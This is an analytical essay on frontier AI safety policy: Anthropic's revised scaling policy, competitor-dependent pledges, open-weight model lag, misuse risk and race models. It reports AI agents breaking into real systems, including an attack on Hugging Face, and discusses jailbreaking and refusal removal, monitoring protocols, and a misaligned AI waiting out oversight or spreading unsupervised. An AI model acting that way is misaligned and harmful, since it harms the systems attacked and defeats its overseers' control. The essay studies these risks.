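Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all frontier developers should do.

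| When an AI can… | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current safeguards or better ones | Make a strong case that neither use of the AI nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at RAND's fourth level |
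| sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Publish its assessment of the AI's abilities, its behaviour and the risk | Make a strong case that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| double the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security, monitor all its AI development and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong case that neither states nor the developer's own staff could use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

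Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it does not guarantee this. The gap is larger in the other two rows. For example, it does not commit to reaching RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, unless others do the same.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is a version of the least-careful-developer claim. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

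Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change, some of which have little to do with rivals. Its tests could often no longer show that a model was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either, so they did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its fifth level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

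The policy does include some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building the kind of AI in the last row of the table, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such an AI, or is about to have one, can make a strong case of its own. One careless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from this second promise. The promise could help keep standards high among careful developers, but it doesn't apply when a competitor is careless, which is when Anthropic expects the most pressure to lower standards.

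### How the exceptions grew

Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has included an exception for dealing with reckless rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop them. Under the second version, from 2024, if another developer had passed or would soon pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own while pressing the US government to act.

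Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from a high standard that it could lower if other developers fell short. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if they raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. By the end of May, it had made three smaller revisions (Anthropic, 2026). In one of them, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it does not commit to pausing.

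OpenAI's rule is closer to Anthropic's second version. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" dangerous capability, and during development too if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI may lower these requirements if it rigorously confirms that another frontier developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

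How much these conditions restrain OpenAI depends on how the risks combine. Suppose the other developer's risk is 20 per cent and OpenAI's rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If the risks are independent, the total rises from 20.8 to 28 per cent, which would break the condition on overall risk. If they overlap completely, the total stays at 20 per cent, and OpenAI could let its own risk rise almost to its rival's level. Being safer than a very careless developer is also a low standard. If every company adopted this clause and believed the risks overlapped, the rest could end up only slightly safer than the least careful one.

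In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still used the existing version to assess the Astra model.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of the four companies cited conditions that depend on competitors. The reviewers urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and could not tell which body inside the company had the power to stop a deployment without executives' agreement. They credited Meta with a more detailed framework than before, but asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance.

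### Honest adjustment or race to the bottom?

In Polborn's model, these retreats would be both an honest response to a problem that no company can solve alone and the race to the bottom itself. Every player responds sensibly to the others, and the result is worse for all of them. Anthropic's reasons may therefore be sincere, and the change may still do harm. Its effect depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge and whether that would have changed how rivals behaved.

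Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a very costly pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended Anthropic's reasoning at length. The company did not lower any existing safeguards, and it must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

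The index reviewers were harsher, accusing the companies of "moving goalposts" and saying that this had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than the written policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both still require safeguards. However, Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead when it judges the industry's risk to be high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to what others are already doing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to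 be cautious about the reviewers' wording, but the change in Anthropic's policy is clear from its text.

The Future of Life Institute also objects that the companies weakened their pledges "despite calling publicly for a pause". These positions can be consistent, since a player in Polborn's model would gladly accept a safe level for everyone but refuse to adopt it alone. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise called for frontier labs and governments to work together to keep safety advancing alongside capabilities.

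A company that takes this position should work hard for common rules. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own argument requires. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before deploying its most capable models. These omissions are better evidence of a race to the bottom than the loss of the pause pledge, because competition does not explain why a company would avoid commitments that demand little of it.

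Dropping the pledge has drawbacks even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, and Williams and Freund doubt that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without adopting its new reports. The worked example suggests another drawback. If there was some chance that Anthropic would keep the pledge, rivals had some reason to expect less competition and therefore less need to cut corners.

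It is hard to tell how much of the retreat any reckless developer caused. Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had arisen, and it named no reckless competitor in either the policy or the announcement. Expecting rivals to be careless can be enough to make a developer lower its standards, since it may already have fallen behind by the time it has proof. But Anthropic also blamed ambiguous tests, US politics and safeguards that it might not have been able to build in any case, so it might have weakened its pledge even if all its rivals had been equally careful.

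### Do good practices spread too?

Safety frameworks have spread widely. Anthropic published the first, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar ones by March 2026. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced classifiers like its own to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to start a "race to the top", so it has an interest in claiming this influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original proposal for such policies to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been following METR's proposal, which would mean that good practices can spread without a particularly careful developer to copy.

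Lawmakers have also borrowed from these frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A voluntary practice can therefore influence companies that would never have copied it by choice.

Anthropic promises in its policy to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It does not promise to delay a model to make that effort. This makes Anthropic likely to copy cheap precautions and much less likely to copy expensive ones.

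Companies may also copy each other's openness about accidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the first disclosure encouraged the second.

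OpenAI's response to the attack is evidence that a reckless developer does not always pull the others down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. If the system reports a likely serious security breach and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs.

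OpenAI took these burdensome precautions without waiting for its rivals, even though the race was close. At the recent pace, two weeks of progress equals more than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on Epoch AI's scale at the start of September. But the pause was short, and it followed an accident that had already harmed another company. OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent a second one, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether a developer would accept a longer delay to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet come close to happening.

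In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This is similar to the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. OpenAI presents the requirement as a practice from other safety-critical industries and says it is still working out the details.

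The companies with the lowest safety grades show less sign of improvement. The index reviewers told Mistral to publish a full safety framework, and found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. This pattern is partly circular, because a company without a good framework gets a lower grade. Still, frameworks have been public for three years, and some developers have easily competed without copying them.

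## Are lagging developers and open-weight releasers the least careful actors that matter?

Several of the developers with the lowest safety grades, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, are some way behind the frontier, which limits the harm their models can do for now. But some dangers depend on a fixed level of capability, and they arise whenever any developer reaches it. If a model of a certain strength can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the first developer to build such a model may guard it well, but its safeguards won't cover equally capable models that other developers build later.

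Many developers who trail the frontier also publish their models' weights, so the actor who matters most may be the downloader with the worst intentions. How soon that becomes a problem depends on the lag, the time between the first developer reaching a level of capability and another developer, or an open-weight model, reaching it.

### How long is the lag?

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model on its capability index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This test favours open models, because one counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required the open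 model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. It used a method from school testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The tasks covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally. V4 Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. The best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

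*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that these models are four to seven months behind in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model was about four months behind in cyber skills, and about six months behind in overall capability.

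Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis to compare models released since 2024. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier.

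| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General capability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; long simulated attacks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability; cyber | 6 months; 4 months |
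| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests is probably the main reason estimates of the lag differ. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI found that it scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions whose problems are public, about the same as GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 per cent on an unpublished software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78, and 46 per cent on a largely unpublished test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 79. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. A malicious user's task is unlikely to resemble a public test, so the longer estimates probably better reflect what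 these models can do in practice.

The lag also depends on the date. It falls when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. By AISI's tests, the lag in cyber skills has shortened from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other groups' data, also described a gap that had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But by Epoch AI's measure of general capability, the lag has grown slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

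All these estimates measure how long an open-weight model took to match an earlier closed model, so they don't show how long it will take to match today's best one. AISI gives this warning about its own figures because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever seen. In July, three months after those jumps, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the best closed models could take full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tests, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

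### Models that nobody outside has seen

The true lag is longer than the measured one, because the measurements start when a closed model becomes public. Its developer may have had it for months by then. OpenAI had o3 for nearly four months before releasing it, so an open-weight model that matched o3 six months after o3's release would have been about ten months behind OpenAI.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own index, which leaves out models without enough public test results. Leading developers sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, for commercial reasons or to keep an advantage. Open-weight developers also have private models, but they have recently published weights soon after announcing a model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of announcing it, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's after two weeks.

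The hidden months give the outside world more time to prepare only if the developer shares the model, or at least a warning, with people who can use it. If only the developer's own staff know about a capability, the public has just the measured lag to prepare for it.

### Cheaper every year

The lag covers only the time until the first open-weight model reaches a given level. After that, the capability keeps getting cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The price of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

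If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, a project that needs $1 million worth of AI today would need about $77,000 worth in a year, $5,900 in two years and $455 in three. Almost anyone in a rich country could then afford a project that today takes the budget of a company or a well-funded criminal group.

The increase in the number of groups that could then attempt it depends on how budgets are distributed. If ten times as many groups can spend 10,000 dollars as can spend 100,000, and the same pattern holds at other sums, a 13-fold fall in cost means 13 times as many capable groups. Very few of them would want to cause a catastrophe, but the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one does.

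These figures are for using a model, not training one, so they don't imply that the number of frontier developers will grow 13-fold. Training a frontier model is still very expensive. The distinction between using and training matters less when weights are open, because a user can start from a model that somebody else has paid to train.

Open-weight models are often cheap by current standards. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well on the short tasks, cost 28 cents. Users can eventually run such models at home without a hosting company, and then nobody can cut them off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

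### From the least careful developer to the least careful user

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. It loses all these options if it publishes the weights, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

Publishing a model's weights therefore makes the risk depend more on the people who use it and less on its developer. Suppose 200 people want to cause a catastrophe and know how to use a model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year if nothing stops them. If the model is open-weight and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent. If the model were closed and its safeguards stopped 95 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, the chance would be 1 per cent. With 13 times as many people,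 it would be 93 per cent for the open model and 12 per cent for the closed one.

The numbers are invented, and 200 may be far too high, but they show why a developer's good intentions don't make its per-developer risk low. It could test its model thoroughly, train it to refuse harmful requests and employ a large safety team, but the 18 per cent would barely change if people who downloaded the weights could remove the refusals. The developer can still control how dangerous the model's abilities are at release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. Leaving out that training would have been a safeguard that was harder to remove, although users might have been able to train the skill in themselves at some expense.

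One release is enough, so this is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse. The companies that make the releases also change. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight models. Its entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French company Mistral, and those for 2026, up to August, come from Z.ai and Moonshot. Anyone who had persuaded Meta to stop in 2023 would have had to persuade different companies by 2026.

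Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much one country's restraint could achieve. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was about six months behind the frontier, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If all the Chinese developers had kept their recent weights private, open-weight models might have been about six months behind instead of three. The extra three months could help people prepare defences, but the capability would still have become public.

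### Do the safeguards on open-weight models work?

Tests in 2026 found that the leading open-weight models would help with serious hacking tasks, even when they refused crude requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used well-known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws, which defenders also do. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

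The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a harsher result from SaferAI, a safety non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result may differ from CAISI's because of how the tasks were worded, since GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on an openly stated bad purpose than on the danger of the work itself.

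Other models did no better. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but asking again got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack simulated networks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test, and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tried. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they had a reason to publish an unflattering comparison. Still, two governments' institutes and a non-profit found much the same weakness in other open-weight models.

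All these tests probably understate the problem, because they measure only what a user can get by asking. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A determined attacker can remove the refusals, so it makes little difference to them whether GLM-5.2 refuses 10 or 90 per cent of requests. Refusals matter more for people who use the developer's own website or who lack the skill to alter a model.

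Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A careless developer's closed models may therefore be nearly as easy to exploit as open ones for a while, but the developer can fix the faults once someone reports them.

### What their developers test and publish

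Open-weight developers publish many results on what their models can do and much less on how safe they are. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it claimed the model was the strongest open one for coding. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber skills, safeguards or resistance to attempts to hijack an AI agent. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web.

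Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3 two months later. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains how Z.ai used 41 tasks to measure the model's ability to build exploits. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

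This is a real change in behaviour, and it came from a company with one of the lower safety grades. But the protection was mostly temporary. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems can operate on Z.ai's own service but not on somebody else's computer, and the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the two-week hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking and have no planned end date for that requirement.

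### What the world can do with the delay

The strongest reason to worry less about laggards is that the world has time to prepare for them. The organisations that received Mythos Preview from Anthropic in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights became public in late August. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 able, like Mythos Preview, to build complete attacks by itself, so the defenders had four to five months before anyone could download a model with that ability.

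If defenders had already fixed every flaw that GLM-5.3 could find, its release would have added little danger. The head start helps less where defences take longer to build. A programmer may be able to fix a software fault in a day, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating most of the population would take much longer than the lag. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point about organisations, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

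Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, because safeguards stopped the leading American models from helping. Z.ai said in August that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. It argues that if attackers can use open models, the world also needs "an open shield". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others, though Papadatos considers this overstated.

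Some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights, and AISI says its own researchers depend on open-weight models for part of their work. Open weights also let users keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can suddenly change. None of these benefits requires the most dangerous capabilities to be open. A researcher studying how models represent goals can often use a year-old model, although a defender trying to keep up with attackers may need one close to the best available.

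Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but he suggests testing all powerful models, open or closed.

### Misuse and loss of control follow different timetables

Lagging developers soon matter for misuse, because a weapon that a terrorist could make with the help of today's best closed model would be just as deadly if made with next year's free one. Unless defences improve in the meantime, safeguards at the leading companies delay this danger by the length of the lag, which is three to eight months according to the estimates above. Papadatos likewise argues that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

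Loss of control to a misaligned AI may depend more on frontier developers, because people know least about the first system at a new level of capability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that present methods can't control systems at that level, and that if they can't, the first developer to run one has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That developer's overall risk is 8 per cent. If it runs the system for some time without a catastrophe, the chance that such systems are uncontrollable falls to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2 per cent. A second developer using the same methods would have a risk of 1.7 per cent, about a fifth of the first one's.

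The leading companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a misaligned AI could also act inside one of these companies months before a customer or a rival had anything comparable. A lagging developer's carelessness would not affect that risk.

But the drop from 8 to 1.7 per cent requires the second developer to be as careful as the first. If the leader avoided disaster only because it monitored its AI closely, or because its misaligned AI was waiting for a better opportunity, its good record is no evidence that a company without monitoring will be safe. The laggard then adds a danger that the leader's experience did not rule out, while the leader's systems are already more capable.

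Open weights can also turn misuse into loss of control. If an open-weight model could survive on its own, a single user could cause this by deliberately setting a downloaded copy to spread and act without supervision. In July 2026 Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack by itself in one of ten attempts. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, so this is far from evidence that the model could survive on its own in the real world.

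## Does adding a careful developer lower the total risk?

If careless developers are going to build dangerous AI regardless, careful people might do more good by building it too. Anthropic is the best-known company to reason this way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company as seeking a middle way between leaving the technology to others, possibly authoritarian governments, and building it too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the odds of an AI disaster aren't fixed, and that when many organisations can build AI, a lot depends on how they do it.

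Suppose a careless developer has a 40 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one with a 5 per cent risk joins the race. If the risks are independent, the total rises to 1 − 0.60 × 0.95, or 43 per cent. If they overlap completely, the total stays at 40 per cent. If only the first developer to arrive matters and each is equally likely to be first, the total falls to 22.5 per cent.

If the developers' risks are independent, adding a developer that poses any risk, even a careful one, raises the total risk unless it also reduces the risk from another developer. The 22.5 per cent figure looks much better only because it assumes that the careless developer can no longer do any harm once the careful one has arrived.

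### How much harm would the newcomer have to prevent?

Call the careless developer's risk p and the newcomer's q. Let c be the chance that the newcomer contains the careless developer's AI when it would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. The newcomer can do this only if its own AI has not already caused one, so under independence the total risk is

q + (1 − q) × p × (1 − c)

Without the newcomer, the total would be p. Entry therefore lowers the total only if

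c > q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

In the example this is (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.95), or about 8 per cent. The formula is the newcomer's odds of causing a catastrophe divided by the careless developer's odds. A newcomer as risky as the careless developer would have to contain that developer's AI every time to avoid raising the total risk.

A new developer may also make the careless one hurry. If this raises the careless developer's risk from 40 to 45 per cent, the newcomer has to contain the careless developer's AI about 18 per cent of the time to keep the total risk from rising. The table gives this break-even chance for some other cases.

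| Newcomer's own risk | Careless developer stays at 40% | Rises to 45% | Rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 18% | 39% |
| 10% | 17% | 26% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% | 44% | 58% |

A newcomer that believes its risk is 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent would need to be nearly five times as good at containment as it thinks it needs to be to avoid raising the total risk, even if nobody speeds up. A company's founders are probably not the best judges of which row of the table describes their company.

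If the two developers' failures overlap completely, any chance of containment is enough to lower the total risk, because the newcomer fails only in circumstances where the careless developer would have failed anyway. But if the newcomer's entry raises the careless developer's risk to 45 per cent, the chance of containment must exceed 12.5 per cent, even with complete overlap.

Anything that removes the same share of the careless developer's risk has the same effect as one AI containing another. In the first case, cutting that risk from 40 per cent to a little under 37 would be enough. A newcomer might do this by inventing a cheap safeguard that the careless developer adopts, or by hiring away some of the people that developer needs. This makes entry easier to justify, but anyone who could do these things without building a frontier model should not build one, because it would add the 5 per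 cent.

### More developers, faster race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a model in which extra labs make the race much more dangerous. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Number of labs | Computing power each uses to advance its AI | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
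|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

This increase comes entirely from labs racing harder, not from separate risks adding up. The model holds the industry's total risk at any given speed constant however many labs there are. Labs race harder because each has more rivals to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller share of the risk. In another version of the model, every lab brings a fixed risk of its own. Each lab may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with every lab from the first to the fifth.

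The third lab adds 22 percentage points in the main version, far more than the five assumed above. This suggests that an entrant could do more harm by hurrying the other labs than through its own AI. The figure isn't a forecast for a careful newcomer, though, because all the labs in the model are identical and the 75 per cent is an assumption about an 18-month race.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the chance that the first one causes a catastrophe. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them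 into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

By contrast, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that adding players makes every player less reckless in the weakest-link model described earlier, but those players don't have to divide a fixed budget between speed and safety.

### Why join a race that everyone loses?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race even though they expect a net loss from achieving it. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

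In a simplified example, two companies each value winning at 1 and would each lose 10 in a catastrophe. Whichever company wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. The winner can therefore expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10, or −0.65. But if one company races anyway, the other can expect −1.5 from staying out and −1.075 from joining with an even chance of winning. So it joins, although both would be better off, at zero, if neither raced.

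The expected loss from a catastrophe is 1.5 whether or not the second company joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the general point that a loss everyone shares doesn't affect the decision, so making it larger deters nobody. That holds only if joining doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, joining stops being worthwhile once it would raise that chance above 19 per cent, or above 17 per cent if the loss from a catastrophe is 20 instead of 10. These limits don't deter a company that thinks it is adding nothing to the danger.

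Whether the companies would stop if they could trust each other to do so depends on the risk. At a 15 per cent risk, neither wants to build the AI alone, since that is worth −0.65. Each prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. At a 5 per cent risk, building alone is worth 0.45, so each company would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop would need enforcement. With these payoffs, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk falls below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The worse a catastrophe is compared with winning, the lower that threshold is.

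More detailed models have the same pattern. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the hazard is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. These results depend on firms believing in the danger, and a careless developer may be careless because it doesn't believe in it.

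### Will rivals slow down if one of them does?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if a company can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. A careful entrant that made such a commitment might reduce the pressure on the others to move quickly instead of adding to it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a condition for this. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals become more likely to win, which has two effects. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to slow down. But a lab with a small chance of winning also gains more from each extra month of speed as its chance rises towards a half. For N equal labs, the first effect is stronger only if

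prize / value every lab keeps anyway > N(N − 2)

With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and with five, more than fifteen times. Below those levels they speed up. The condition applies only to small changes. In the paper's main example, which has three labs, the other two slow down partway when one lab cuts its research drastically. This gives much less protection than applying the same rule to all three labs.

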